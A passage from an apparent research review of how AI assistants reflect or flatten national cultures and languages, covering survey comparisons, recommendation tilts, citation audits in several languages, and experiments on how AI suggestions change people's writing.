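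The language of a prompt can also change an answer without making it more local. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* found that in English, models rated the same symptoms of depression as more severe than in Chinese and were more likely to recommend a therapist, much as people do in comparable experiments. *Clash of Languages* (2026) found no such match when it tested 16 languages on 14 political topics. The language of the prompt changed the answers, but not in line with the values that surveys find among each language's speakers. When the paper grouped languages by the models' answers, the groups matched the usual division of the world into civilisations barely better than chance.

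A request in French is weak evidence of where the user is, since it could come from Montreal, Paris or Dakar. If a model did associate French with a place, that place would most likely be France.

### Models built in China and Europe

There is only weak survey evidence that a model reflects the culture of the country where it was built, as governments sometimes hope. Nguyen and Ahmad found that the Chinese models Qwen and Yi leaned toward self-expression values, as the American ones did. In the Hofstede comparison, DeepSeek's two models were further from China than from any of the other five countries, and the French company Mistral's model was not close to any of the six, including France.

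Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, tested the idea with an American model (Gemma 3 12B), a Polish one (Bielik) and a Chinese one (Qwen3-4B). For each of 63 profiles, defined by country, sex, age and education, they compared the spread of a model's answers with the spread in the World Values Survey.

Their measure, the Wasserstein distance, is how far answers must move on average to turn one spread into the other. Suppose half of a group strongly agrees with a statement and half agrees, while the model always agrees. Half of the model's answers would have to move one step, an average of 0.5 steps per answer. Dividing by the three steps between the ends of a four-point scale gives 0.17, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible.

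None of the models favoured its home country. The worst score of all, 0.436, came from the Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, on Chinese respondents. Qwen3-4B was also by far the smallest of the three models, so its poor result may be due more to its size than its origin.

By contrast, *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* (Kan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Western models put autonomy first and Chinese models harmony. *AI models as cultural beings* (Tan, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares ChatGPT with the Chinese ErnieBot and also finds distinct cultural outlooks.

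These results compare models with each other, so they are compatible with the poor survey matches. A Chinese model can favour harmony more than ChatGPT does and still give answers closer to those of the American public than the Chinese public. Much of the similarity between models could come from their training text, since developers everywhere draw on the same English-heavy web.

Retraining a model on survey answers takes little compute, but it has side effects. Czolgowski and Iyasele retrained Bielik on fewer than 1,200 examples aimed at the five profiles it matched worst. This took under 15 minutes on one graphics processor and cut the model's error by 16.8%, but the profiles it matched worst changed from older Americans to older Chinese people.

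### Films and singers

Tao and colleagues caution that a model's answers to a questionnaire may not predict what it does in ordinary use. A model whose answers reflect Finnish values could still recommend only Hollywood films, or only Iranian ones.

Andre, Dyer and colleagues (2025) tested recommendations in *Revealing Potential Biases in LLM-Based Recommender Systems in the Cold Start Setting*. "Cold start" means the system knows nothing about the user's past choices. They gave Google's Gemma 3 12B a list of 500 highly rated films and had it pick 20 for a user, telling it one fact about the user or none. They repeated this five times for each kind of user and counted films from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand as Western.

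| Description of the user | Western films among the picks |
|---|---|
| None | 91.3% |
| "an American" | 94.0% |
| "a German" | 91.3% |
| "a Muslim" | 85.3% |
| "a Chinese" | 48.0% |
| "an Asian" | 45.3% |
| "a Japanese" | 22.0% |
| "an African" | 96.0% |

The model recommends films to a user with no description much as it does to a German or an American. Its recommendations can change a great deal, though, since a Japanese user gets mostly non-Western films. The African result is so strange that the researchers suspect a quirk in the training data. The list may simply have included few African films.

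The main weakness of the 91.3% figure is that the study doesn't report how many of the 500 films were Western. If 450 were, random picks would be Western 90% of the time and the model added almost no tilt, but if 350 were, the random rate would be 70% and the model added a strong one. The list came from the films with the highest viewer ratings on IMDb, so much of the tilt may have been in the list before the model chose from it.

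Even with that number, one would have to choose a baseline to compare the picks with, and each option favours some group. India makes more films a year than the United States, so a baseline of all existing films would look odd to most users in Europe. A baseline of current viewing would reproduce the dominance that supporters of local content want to correct. The fairest baseline is what the user would enjoy, but it is also the hardest to measure, and the study has no data on it. Nationality is an unreliable guide to it, since a user who mentions being Japanese may well be tired of Japanese films.

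The "Western" category is also too broad to be useful for the teenager in Montreal, because a list of twenty Quebec films and a list of twenty Hollywood films would both score 100% in this test.

The same study shows that adapting to a user's identity can lead to stereotyping. With a smaller version of Gemma, action films made up 35.0% of the picks for a user with no description, 40.5% for "a boy" and 14.8% for "a girl". When the prompt to the 12B model added that the user was a fan of action films, the lists for different groups became more alike. A stated taste can therefore override a stereotype, which is a reason to let people say what they want instead of guessing from their nationality. Gemma 3 12B is a small open model, much weaker than those behind today's leading assistants, and it chose from a list, whereas an assistant would draw on memory or search.

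Kruspe (2025), in *Musical ethnocentrism in Large Language Models*, asked ChatGPT-4 and Mistral's Mixtral for the "Top 100" singers, bands, solo musicians, instrumentalists and composers, and then for each one's country of origin. The lists leaned heavily toward the West, especially the United States, and included few artists from Asia or Africa. There were a surprising number of Americans even among the composers, where one would expect Europeans.

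ChatGPT named slightly more musicians from Spain and South America when prompted in Spanish, and slightly more from China when prompted in Chinese. Mixtral's French origin made some difference. Its lists were a little more varied than ChatGPT's, especially for Africa, though the additions came more from English-speaking African countries than from French-speaking ones.

In a second experiment, the models rated every country's music for qualities such as creativity and complexity. Asian and African countries scored low on almost everything except tradition, where India did well. Kruspe suspects that the training text treats this music mainly as folklore.

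A request for a "top 100" is loaded because it suggests worldwide fame, which is itself unequal. Kruspe accepts that users may expect such a list, and asks whether a model should meet that expectation or broaden it. The French news site's test, in which four assistants overwhelmingly favored the rock canon, raises the same question. None of these studies asked users what they wanted.

### What training after the first stage removes

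In *Narrowing the Horizon* (September 2026), Peter, Simperl and Devlin compared models before and after post-training, the feedback stage that adjusts a model toward preferred answers. They asked eight families of open models 64 versions of a question about the best solution to climate change, 50 times each, and sorted the answers into 48 topics. The answers from before post-training reflect what a model learned from text, which gives the study a baseline that the film and music tests lack. Any difference afterwards comes from the adjustment.

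Post-training narrowed the range of answers, more so in large models than in small ones. The odds that a large post-trained model would mention renewable energy were about 45 times those of the smaller original model. If the original mentioned renewables in 10% of its answers, odds of one to nine, then 45 times those odds would be five to one, or about 83% of answers. Social and political approaches and alternative economic systems became much rarer. In answers about poverty, worker retraining and universal basic income became more common, while rental and pension reform became less common.

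The study measures topics and does not directly measure national culture. The researchers acknowledge that not all narrowing is bad, because post-training also removes toxic and irrelevant answers. They found that telling commercial models to brainstorm very different solutions before answering restored some of the lost variety, and that a model specialised in climate questions kept more of the original range.

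The result bears on a remedy that governments like, supplying developers with more text in their language. If post-training pushes answers toward the few that most people approve of, the extra text could have little effect on what a model suggests. Peter and colleagues' design could test this by asking an open model for five films, before and after post-training, and checking the answers against a list of Quebec titles. If the titles appear before post-training but not after, more text will not bring them back.

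## Audits of the sources assistants cite

Web search can fill some of the gaps in what an assistant's model learned, or it can add a bias of its own. To find out which, researchers ask assistants questions in several languages and record the pages they cite. These audits are more relevant to a legal requirement than exams, questionnaires or recommendation tests, because a duty to surface local content would apply to the kind of answer the audits examine.

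Assistants may cite few local pages because search misses them or because few good ones exist. Suppose good local pages exist for 90% of the questions people ask in some language, search finds one for 40% of those questions, and the assistant cites it 90% of the time. Local pages will then appear in about 32% of answers (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.9). The result is the same if good pages exist for only 40% of questions but search finds them 90% of the time. A rule on ranking could help a lot when search misses existing pages, but it would do almost nothing when nobody has written them. Money for local publishing would do more in that case.

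### Same-day news in six languages

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots on questions whose answers always appeared on at least one page in the language of the question. For 14 days in February 2026, the Stanford-led team collected the day's top stories from six BBC services: US and Canada (in English), Afrique (in French), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Local journalists write for these services rather than simply translating an English feed. Each day the team used an AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, to turn each service's stories into 25 questions in the same language. Each question had five options and asked for a detail such as a date, a figure or a place. One in Hindi asked when and where on a road in Kanpur a Lamborghini had crashed.

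Six commercial models then answered all 2,100 questions with their own web search switched on. The table gives the percentage that each got right.

| Model | English | French (Africa) | Arabic | Russian | Turkish | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.6 | 94.9 | 97.7 | 98.0 | 96.3 | 90.0 |
| Grok 4 | 96.9 | 96.0 | 97.7 | 98.0 | 95.7 | 86.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.0 | 94.3 | 90.9 | 97.4 | 95.7 | 88.0 |
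| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 95.7 | 90.6 | 91.1 | 90.6 | 92.6 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5 | 88.6 | 85.7 | 87.4 | 86.9 | 85.7 | 75.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 74.3 | 72.0 | 70.6 | 68.3 | 74.3 | 54.6 |
| Average | 91.3 | 88.9 | 89.2 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 79.3 |

Four of the six models correctly answered more than 90% of the questions, which covered events the BBC had reported only hours earlier. In 2022, the best systems with search scored about 60% on a roughly comparable test.

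Every model did worst in Hindi. The assistants got about one in five Hindi questions wrong, compared with about one in ten in the other languages. French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish all came within 2.4 points of English, so the assistants were not generally much worse outside English. Poor command of Hindi is not a good explanation for the gap, because models from the same period did about as well in Hindi as in English on exams.

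Part of the gap comes from the topics covered. BBC Hindi runs more local, transport and education news than the other services, and the assistants did worse on these topics in every language. When Suzgun and colleagues compared stories on the same topic, the gap shrank but did not close.

The team also ran the questions with web search switched off. The models' scores on the English questions fell by 31 to 46 points, so most of their skill with fresh news comes from search. The smallest gain from search in Hindi was GPT-5's 15 points, about half its gain in English. Without search, GPT-5 could already guess about 60% of the Hindi answers from background knowledge and the five options, and search improved on that much less than it should have.

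### How an answer goes wrong

One of the Hindi questions was about the share of the world's merchant sailors who are Indian. The BBC Hindi article gave 7%. An assistant that received the question in Hindi searched the web and got back English pages, such as those on the shipping site Marine Insight or English Wikipedia, which put the share at 10–12%. It then answered from the English page.

The assistant read and reasoned correctly. The two figures cover different groups and dates, so both may be correct, and the answer is an error only because the question came from the BBC article. Suzgun and colleagues call such answers "smart wrong". Someone who asked about the 7% after seeing it in a Hindi news story would get a defensible number from another context, with no sign that a Hindi source contained a different figure.

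The same thing happens within English. Another question was about the budget per episode of *Heated Rivalry*, a Canadian television drama. The BBC had reported less than C$5 million, which it converted to US$3.6 million. Claude found four sources, and two of them, including the Canadian trade publication Playback, gave a figure under 5 million. It chose C$3.6 million, from the *Harvard Independent*, and so probably mistook a US dollar figure for a Canadian one. The search had returned the local source, but Claude did not use its figure.

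Three AI models sorted all 1,497 wrong answers into eight types, and the majority view decided each case. In 38.8% of cases the assistant had found nothing useful, and in 32.7% it had found a page on the right topic but with different details. Search therefore accounts for 71.5% of the errors, while misreading the right page accounts for 3.3%. The three models were unanimous in only 54.5% of cases, so the exact split is uncertain, but search would still be the main cause even if its true share were fifteen points lower. "Search" includes choices the assistant's model makes, such as how to phrase the query and which results to use.

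Pages with the wrong details caused 38.5% of the Hindi errors and 39.5% of the errors on the French-language African service. French has plenty of text online, so the problem seems to come partly from the local stories and not only from the language. In Russian, the more common failure was finding nothing useful (48.8% of errors), often because the assistant retrieved a different story about the same person or organisation.

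### What the Hindi and Russian answers cited

English Wikipedia received 3.1% of all citations in answers to Hindi questions, more than any other site. The next three were the *Hindustan Times* (2.5%), Aaj Tak (2.2%) and *India Today* (2.1%), of which only Aaj Tak publishes mainly in Hindi. In answers to Russian questions, English Wikipedia and the *Guardian* together received 5.4%, while RBC, the most-cited Russian-language outlet, received 2.2%. Across all six services, nine of the ten most-cited sites were in English, and the exception was Turkey's Anadolu Agency.

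These comparisons are less damning than they sound, because Wikipedia could top the list for Hindi even if most citations went to Hindi pages. An encyclopaedia covers every subject on one site, while Hindi news is spread over many. The four sites named for Hindi add up to only 9.9% of citations, and Suzgun and colleagues do not report how many of the rest were in Hindi.

The three news outlets on that list are also all Indian, and together they received more than twice as many citations as English Wikipedia. People who want Hindi answers to draw on Hindi journalism therefore have more reason to complain than those who want them to draw on Indian journalism.

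The counting method has gaps too. The team gave each web domain a single language, so a small Hindi section on a mostly English site counts as English. Google's Gemini models return their citations as redirect links that the team could not trace automatically. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro were the two most accurate models in Hindi, and it would be useful to know whether that was because they found more Hindi pages. Nobody can calculate a local citation share for Hindi from these data.

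The assistants answered 89.9% of the Russian questions correctly, so citing English pages need not make answers less accurate. The objection in the Russian case is about whose account the reader gets. Some readers would rather have the *Guardian* than an outlet that works under Russian censorship, and an assistant that leans toward English sources may be helping them.

Assistants may also fail to cite a page, even the best one available, because its publisher does not let AI companies use it. The BBC restricts automated collection of its pages and has threatened the AI search company Perplexity with legal action over it. Claude and GPT-4o mini never cited the BBC, and GPT-5 cited it in 0.2% of answers. Grok cited it in 28.5%, which Suzgun and colleagues suspect reflects a looser approach to such restrictions. They also mention an analysis by the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British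 think tank, that found no BBC pages in ChatGPT's answers about UK news.

These restrictions can't easily explain the Hindi gap, because they presumably apply to all six BBC services. Grok, which was able to cite the BBC, did so between 7.9 and 9.2 times a day for each of the other five services, but only 2.1 times a day for Hindi. Because the publisher and the assistant were the same and the Hindi articles existed, this is the best evidence in the study that something between the Hindi page and the model was failing.

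Several features of the design limit how widely the results apply. The BBC is a large, well-indexed publisher, so results for a small Hindi newspaper would probably be worse. All the requests came from servers in the United States, and search engines adjust results by location, so a user in Delhi might have received more Hindi pages. The four companies have also released newer models since February and may have changed their search systems.

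The multiple-choice format overstates the models' accuracy. When the team repeated the exercise on one day in April without the options, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points, though the models ranked in the same order. GPT-5's accuracy in Arabic fell by 32 points. The Arabic result is based on only 25 questions, but it suggests that offering five options may obscure gaps in languages other than Hindi.

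### Mental-health questions in seven languages

Local sources matter especially for health questions, because a crisis line in one country is useless in another. In *Sources of Truth*, Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026) audited the free versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overview, the AI-written summary that appears above Google's search results. In June and July 2026, seven people asked questions by hand, logged out, and copied down every source. They asked 20 questions in English and three of these in Spanish, Japanese, Ukrainian, Hindi, Nepali and Twi, a language of Ghana. The three questions were how depression is diagnosed, what crisis resources there are for suicidal thoughts, and which sources of mental-health information are most trustworthy. With two wordings of each question, three products and five repetitions, this gave 90 answers in each language other than English.

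The researchers measured localisation in two ways. The first was the share of citations to sites with the domain of a country where people speak the language, such as .jp for Japanese or .mx for Spanish. The second also counted pages whose address marked them as being in the language, wherever the site was based.

| Language of the question | Address in a country where people speak it | Same, plus pages marked as in the language |
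|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 77.3% | 78.4% |
| Ukrainian | 31.1% | 42.6% |
| Hindi | 11.8% | 35.9% |
| Spanish | 11.3% | 46.2% |
| Twi | 2.5% | 37.6% |

Only 11.3% of the citations for Spanish questions came from countries where Spanish is a national language. Most of the other Spanish-language material came from the United States, especially the Spanish pages of government sites such as MedlinePlus. Those pages are careful and clearly written, but they describe the American health system, and a reader in Bogotá would do better with information about Colombian services.

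However, everyone who asked the questions was in the United States. For a Spanish speaker in Texas, an American crisis line is the right answer, and a product that guessed the user's location correctly would have produced much the same figures. The results could therefore reflect either sensible localisation or neglect of Latin America. The Spanish questions also contain grammatical mistakes (*los fuentes* for *las fuentes*, for example), which may have affected the search results.

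The measures are rough in other ways. A Mexican hospital with a .com address doesn't count as Mexican, so the first column is probably too low. The second column relies on the address alone, and the researchers did not check that the links worked or led to the right pages. That matters most for Twi, where 37.6% is surprisingly high for a language with so little text online.

Some answers cited no sources, local or otherwise. ChatGPT cited none in 33% of its Twi answers and 23% of its Japanese ones, and Google's AI Overview cited none in 30% of its Hindi answers. Perplexity averaged eight to eleven sources per answer in every language. Since the products have the same web to draw on, this difference must come from how each company built its search and citation system.

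A question in Hindi about how depression is diagnosed brought up a citation for Broadway tickets to *Hamilton*, next to pages on the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale. Nguyen and colleagues attribute such errors to matching on similar words. This match would make little sense unless an English name had entered the search at some point.

Nguyen and colleagues explain their results mainly by the supply of pages in each language. Japan has many official and academic health sites, so answers in Japanese cite local sources. Answers in Ukrainian rely heavily on pages that foreign governments wrote for refugees. The researchers conclude that assistants use whatever good material they can find in a language, and that the main problem is a shortage of pages. But they infer this from the pattern of results and did not count the pages available in each language.

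Their follow-up test points partly the other way. A few days after the main audit ended, they sent the same questions to the models the three companies offer to developers, with web search available. The share of citations with an address in a Spanish-speaking country rose from 11.3% to 28.4%. The corresponding share rose from 11.8% to 25.9% for Hindi and from 31.1% to 45.4% for Ukrainian. The web can hardly have changed in those few days, so the consumer products must have left out local pages that existed.

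The comparison is loose. The rented models may not be the ones behind the free products, and they cited fewer pages in total, so a larger share of local pages doesn't necessarily mean more of them. Even so, it is hard to see how a shortage of material alone would produce the difference.

### Changing the language and nothing else

In an audit, an assistant may cite an English page over a local one because the English page is more detailed or better written, not because of its language. Two experiments avoid this problem by controlling what the model reads. Both cover only the stage where the model writes its answer, after search has returned pages.

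In *Linguistic Nepotism*, Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2026) changed the language of source pages while keeping their content the same. They began with everyday questions in English, such as how fingerprint unlocking works on a phone, and a handful of relevant English pages for each. A strong model wrote a short report on each question, citing a page after every statement. They kept only the 792 statements whose citations other AI models confirmed as correct.

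Then they gave a second model the question, the pages and one statement, and checked whether it cited the correct page. They did this once with all the pages in English and once with only the correct page machine-translated into another language. If the model stops citing the page after translation, the language must be responsible in some way, since the content is the same.

All six models tested cited the page less accurately when it was not in English. The accuracy of Llama 3.3, the largest model, fell from 85.9% in English to 77.4% in French and 67.3% in Swahili. Averaged over the six models, the loss was about 8 points for Spanish, 9 for French, 18 for Bengali and 24 for Swahili. The loss was largest when the page was in the middle of the list.

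Some of what the researchers call a preference for English is probably difficulty reading other languages. Aya 23, a small model, cited the right page 60.0% of the time in English and 22.4% in Swahili, which it may hardly understand. Translation errors could add to the loss, although the researchers found no meaningful link between translation quality and the size of the effect. A Swahili publisher loses the citation in either case, but the remedy depends on the cause. A model that can't read Swahili needs training in the language, while one that reads it but favours English needs a change in how it chooses sources.

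The models favored English less when the question was in another language. In 28 of 48 combinations of model and language, accuracy was highest when the correct page was in the language of the question and the other pages were in English. The models seem to favor the user's language, including when that language is English.

Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where's Waldo?*, released in October, isolated this leaning more cleanly by keeping the pages the same and changing only the language of the question. They used Wikipedia, where different volunteers write each language edition separately, and looked for facts that someone had added to the French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali edition but that were missing from the English article. This gave about 12,000 questions, each in both English and the other language. They tested each model only on questions that it could not answer unaided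 and that concerned facts newer than its training data, so that it had to rely on the pages.

Each model received two articles on the same subject, one in English and one in the other language. In one condition, only the other-language article contained a particular fact. In the other, the researchers altered the English article to contradict that fact. For example, the Japanese article on the cartoon character Cinnamoroll gives 3 March 2023 as the launch date of the character's YouTube channel, while the altered English article gave 7 April.

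When only one article contained the fact, the language of the question made little difference to whether the commercial models found it. GPT-5.5 cited the non-English article 99.6% of the time when the question was in the article's language and 97.7% of the time when it was in English. The three small open models did worse, with gaps of 12 to 18 percentage points between the two question languages.

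When the articles disagreed, every model tended to follow the one in the language of the question. GPT-5.5 cited the non-English article 89.9% of the time when asked in that article's language and 19.7% when asked in English. Across the eight models, the share of answers that matched the non-English article was on average 55.7 percentage points higher when the question was in that article's language. The same thing happened when the researchers swapped the articles so that the English one was correct, and when they added four pages from a web search, although they tested the added pages on only 100 questions.

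This design addresses the objection about reading ability, at least for the commercial models, because a model that could not read Bengali or Korean would have failed when only the article in that language contained the fact. The researchers argue that a model that cannot tell which account is right should tell the user that the sources disagree, but in practice a user sees one account and never learns of the other.

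Both experiments found that models favor pages in the language of the question, but they seem to disagree about how strongly when only one page is useful. In a further test in *Linguistic Nepotism*, models were more likely to cite an irrelevant English page when the relevant one was in another language, whereas in *Where's Waldo?* GPT-5.5 almost always found the useful article. The difference probably lies in the models, since *Linguistic Nepotism* tested only open models, and small open models also struggled in *Where's Waldo?* The newer result is the better guide to the leading assistants.

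Developers can change this behaviour. Ki and colleagues retrained small open models on a modest set of the conflicting cases, and the gap for Llama 3.1 fell from 63.0 points to 1.5. However, they knew in advance which article was right, and a company training a model on real news often would not.

### Which languages lack pages and which lack visibility

The experiments suggest that a model given a Hindi question, a Hindi page and an English page would lean toward the Hindi page. The assistants in the news audit often answered Hindi questions from English pages, so those answers probably went wrong because the Hindi pages had not reached the assistants. Neither experiment included Hindi, but the second found the same leaning in Bengali, a related language with far less text online.

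The fault would then lie in the search. Suzgun and colleagues list four possible causes that they could not separate from outside the companies: English coverage may dominate the events in question, the models' training may favour English, the search engine may rank English pages higher, or the model may phrase its search in a way that brings up English pages. Only the first concerns how much coverage exists in each language. It could well explain the results for the sailors, since there is much more about them in English, but it does not explain those for a car crash in Kanpur well.

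For Hindi news, the evidence favours ranking as the explanation, if ranking includes whether the search engine has stored the page at all. Ranking probably explains the Spanish results too. More than twenty countries use Spanish as their main language and publish health information in it, and the follow-up test found more of their pages than the consumer products did. It is unclear how much of the tilt towards American sources would disappear if someone asked from Mexico City.

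Japanese has neither problem on health questions, and Russian and Turkish news answers were about as accurate as English ones. The results for Ukrainian are mixed. Foreign governments have written much of the Ukrainian-language material available to cite, but the rented models still found a larger share of pages from Ukraine itself.

For Twi and Nepali, a shortage of pages is the more likely explanation. Only 3.3% of the citations for these two languages had a Ghanaian or Nepali address. As with Hausa, a language can have very many speakers but few pages. In the figures that Ki and colleagues use, Korean has 437,000 Wikipedia articles for 80 million speakers, or 5.5 per thousand, while Bengali has 64,000 for 337 million, or 0.2 per thousand. Even a small supply can include information that an assistant would not find in English. The same study found about a thousand recent additions to Bengali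 Wikipedia with facts that the English edition lacked.

None of the four studies included Welsh, Basque, Māori or an Indigenous language of the Americas. But the experiments suggest a problem for speakers of such languages, who may well use the dominant language with an assistant. If a Welsh speaker asks in English about a dispute over a village school, and the Welsh and English reports differ, the assistant will probably follow the English one, even if the Welsh one is easy to find.

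When a teenager in Montreal asks a question in French, the assistant is more likely to use a page in French than one in English. No study has yet tested how an assistant chooses between a page from Paris and one from Quebec.

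## Studies of the people who use assistants

An assistant's leanings affect a culture only if people follow them, by choosing what it suggests, writing the way it does or switching from their own language to talk to it. A teenager in Montreal who gets five American titles from an assistant can still watch a Quebec film. Researchers have mostly run experiments on writing, because they can give AI help to half of a group and compare the texts.

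### Indian essays with American suggestions

For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to do research tasks. All of them had lived their whole lives in one country. Each wrote four short texts in English: one about a favourite food, one about a favourite public figure, one about a favourite festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to get suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed, and the rest wrote alone. The suggestions appeared as grey text of up to ten words, which writers could accept with the Tab key or ignore by continuing to type. The researchers told the model the topic but not the writer's country.

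The first suggestions Indian writers saw were mostly Western. The first food was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. The first public figure was Western in all but one case, and was never the person the writer ended up describing. Indians still relied on the suggestions more than Americans did, with suggested text making up 53% of the average Indian essay and 42% of the average American one. The suggestions saved both groups about a third of their writing time. The researchers conclude that Americans gained more from the tool, but this is true only per accepted suggestion.

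The researchers turned each essay into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and scored how similar pairs of essays on the same topic were. An identical pair would score 1. Pairs of one Indian and one American essay scored 0.48 on average without AI and 0.54 with it. That rise is 0.44 standard deviations, which researchers usually call a small to medium effect. Essays from the same country were also more alike with AI, by 0.26 standard deviations among Indians and 0.33 among Americans.

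A rise in similarity doesn't show which group changed, so the researchers compared each country's AI-assisted essays with the other's unassisted essays. AI brought Indian essays 0.22 standard deviations closer to Americans' unassisted writing, and American essays 0.12 closer to Indians' unassisted writing. The shift toward American writing was larger, but neither was large. The significance tests also overstate the certainty of these results, because they treat thousands of pairs of essays as independent when the same 118 people wrote all of them.

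The emails are better evidence of a change in style, since a request for leave need not mention any dish or festival. The researchers trained a simple program to tell Indian from American writers. It was right on 82.9% of emails written without AI and 60% of those written with it. Always guessing "Indian" would have scored 55% on the assisted emails, so the program could barely tell the two groups apart. Across all four tasks, its accuracy fell only from 90.6% to 83.5%.

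Agarwal and colleagues also read the essays for cultural detail. One Indian who wrote about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family, lighting earthen lamps and honouring cows. Another, who wrote with AI, chose the same festival for "the lights and sweets" and called it a time of happiness and warmth. That essay also mentioned lamps, fireworks and painting the house, but not religion. An unassisted essay on biryani described the Malabar recipe, which uses nutmeg, and the pickle and date chutney served with it. An assisted one praised the dish's "rich flavors and spices" and said it melts in the mouth. Different people wrote these essays, so the examples illustrate a contrast between groups and don't show how AI changed any one person's text.

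Some changes made the writing plainer, but AI also made the Indians' vocabulary more varied. Indians who wrote alone repeated words more than Americans did, but with AI this difference disappeared.

The experiment gives weaker evidence about what people choose, which is closer to what a law on surfacing would regulate. Among Indians who wrote alone, 13 of 24 (54%) picked an Indian public figure, against 16 of 36 (44%) of those with suggestions. Four more Indian names among the assisted writers would have closed the gap. Three people with suggestions chose sushi as a favourite food, and nobody who wrote alone did. Christmas came up about equally often in both groups. The researchers accept that the sample is too small for firm conclusions about preferences.

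### Emails to a boss in Japan and the United States

English was a second language for many of the Indian participants, so some of the convergence might have come from better English. This is unlikely to be the main reason, because Agarwal and colleagues found that the suggestions reduced grammatical errors about equally in both groups. Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* by having people write in their native languages.

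In one study, 86 Japanese and 89 American employees wrote three emails to a boss, one asking a favour, one disagreeing and one refusing a task. They wrote the first without help, but for the other two they could click a button for a ready-made draft, once in a direct style and once in an indirect one. In the direct draft of a last-minute request for leave to attend a friend's wedding, missing it is "truly not an option for me". The indirect draft contains several apologies, including one for "this selfish request".

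The researchers counted markers of indirectness and politeness, such as apologies and softened requests, per 100 words. Japanese participants used more of these than Americans when writing alone. The Japanese count changed by 3.70 markers per 100 words with the direct draft and 0.23 with the indirect draft. The American count changed by 0.53 with the direct draft and 4.90 with the indirect one.

Sakai and colleagues conclude that a draft changes people's style more when it clashes with their culture. That is true of the finished emails, but it follows almost automatically from how little people edited. Draft text made up between 87% and 95% of the average email. If someone who normally uses six markers per 100 words gets a draft with two and keeps 90% of it, the email will contain about 2.4 markers per 100 words (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 6), a fall of 3.6. If the draft already has six, nothing changes.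 The experiment therefore mainly shows that people send the tool's drafts with light edits.

Real drafts would probably clash less with local custom than those in the experiment, because the researchers picked the pairs of drafts that differed most in style. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all wrote more indirectly when the researchers prompted them in Japanese than in English, so a Japanese employee who asks for help in Japanese is likely to get a less direct draft than the one in the experiment.

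The figures also cover only the 97% of Japanese participants and 64% of Americans who clicked for a draft both times. Some of those who declined said that writing the email themselves felt more genuine. The average effect on all American employees would therefore be smaller than reported.

Japanese and American participants still wrote clearly different emails without AI help, at a time when Gmail and Outlook both offered AI drafts. Sakai and colleagues take this as a sign that the feared loss of cultural differences has not happened, at least not yet. Neither they nor Agarwal and colleagues asked participants to write again without help after using the tool, so the two experiments show that assistance changes the text but can't show whether it changes how people write on their own.

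### From assisted text to human thought

In *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) review research in linguistics, psychology and computer science. They argue that models trained to predict likely words favour common ways of writing, seeing and reasoning, that people who rely on the same few models absorb these patterns, and that the text these people produce trains the next models. They fear that human thought will become less varied as a result, and that groups will become worse at solving problems. The amount of evidence differs for each step of this argument.

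| Step in the argument | What researchers have measured | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Models write more uniformly than people | Less variety of style and content in model texts than in human ones | That prompting and retraining can't fix this |
| People's assisted work becomes more alike | Short experiments on essays, opinions and brainstorming | That the effect lasts through years of ordinary use |
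| Public writing becomes more alike | Falling variety of style on Reddit and in scientific writing | That AI caused most of the fall |
| People think more alike even without AI | Weaker memory and less integrated brain activity in people writing essays with AI | That the effects persist and make people resemble one another |
| Models and users narrow each other | Less variety in models trained on AI-written text | That this happens at the scale of a society |
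| Groups solve problems less well | Benefits of varied thinking in research unrelated to AI | That AI removes enough variety to matter |

The review's best evidence that assistants affect people as well as the text they write comes from an experiment in which participants wrote with a model that researchers had set up to be positive or negative about social media. In a survey afterwards, participants' own answers had shifted toward the model's slant. Their opinions changed, at least for a while, but the model was built to push one view. An assistant that only leans toward Christmas and pizza may have a weaker effect.

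Sourati and colleagues say the field lacks long-term studies. A half-hour experiment can show that the AI caused a difference, because participants are randomly assigned to use it, but not whether the difference grows with daily use, fades as people learn to edit, or disappears when they stop using the AI. Trends on Reddit cover years of real writing, but they can't show that AI caused a change. The mix of people who post there also changes, and Sourati and colleagues note that variation in language was already shrinking as communication technology spread around the world.

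The reviewers may also be too pessimistic about the models. They attribute the pull toward common answers to next-word prediction and doubt that prompting affects more than the surface. Jain and colleagues, who found that models kept comparing time to a river, tried telling the models what a meaningful difference would be. For creative writing, they told them to vary tone, genre, theme and point of view instead of just giving "diverse" answers. The spread of the metaphors, measured on a two-dimensional map of their embeddings, grew 1.6 times for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 1.7 times for GPT-4o and 3.5 times for Claude 4 Sonnet. Developers could build such instructions into their products, but the test covered only the models' writing, not whether users would also write more varied texts.

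### Which language bilingual people use with an assistant

People who speak two or more languages have to choose one each time they open an assistant. The choice affects the content of the reply as well as its language, because models tend to follow sources in the language of the question.

Curaçao and Aruba, two Caribbean islands in the Kingdom of the Netherlands, are a good place to study this. Most people there use four languages: Dutch, English, Spanish and a creole spelled Papiamentu in Curaçao and Papiamento in Aruba. The creole has about 250,000 to 350,000 speakers and little digital text, but it is the main language in 79% of homes in Curaçao.

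*Beyond Bilingual* (Bush, Minnaar and colleagues, 2026) asked 42 university students, most of them from the two islands, which language they preferred in different settings. Most preferred the creole with friends (83%) and family (74%), and Dutch at university (60%). With AI, 67% preferred English, which was not the top choice in any other setting.

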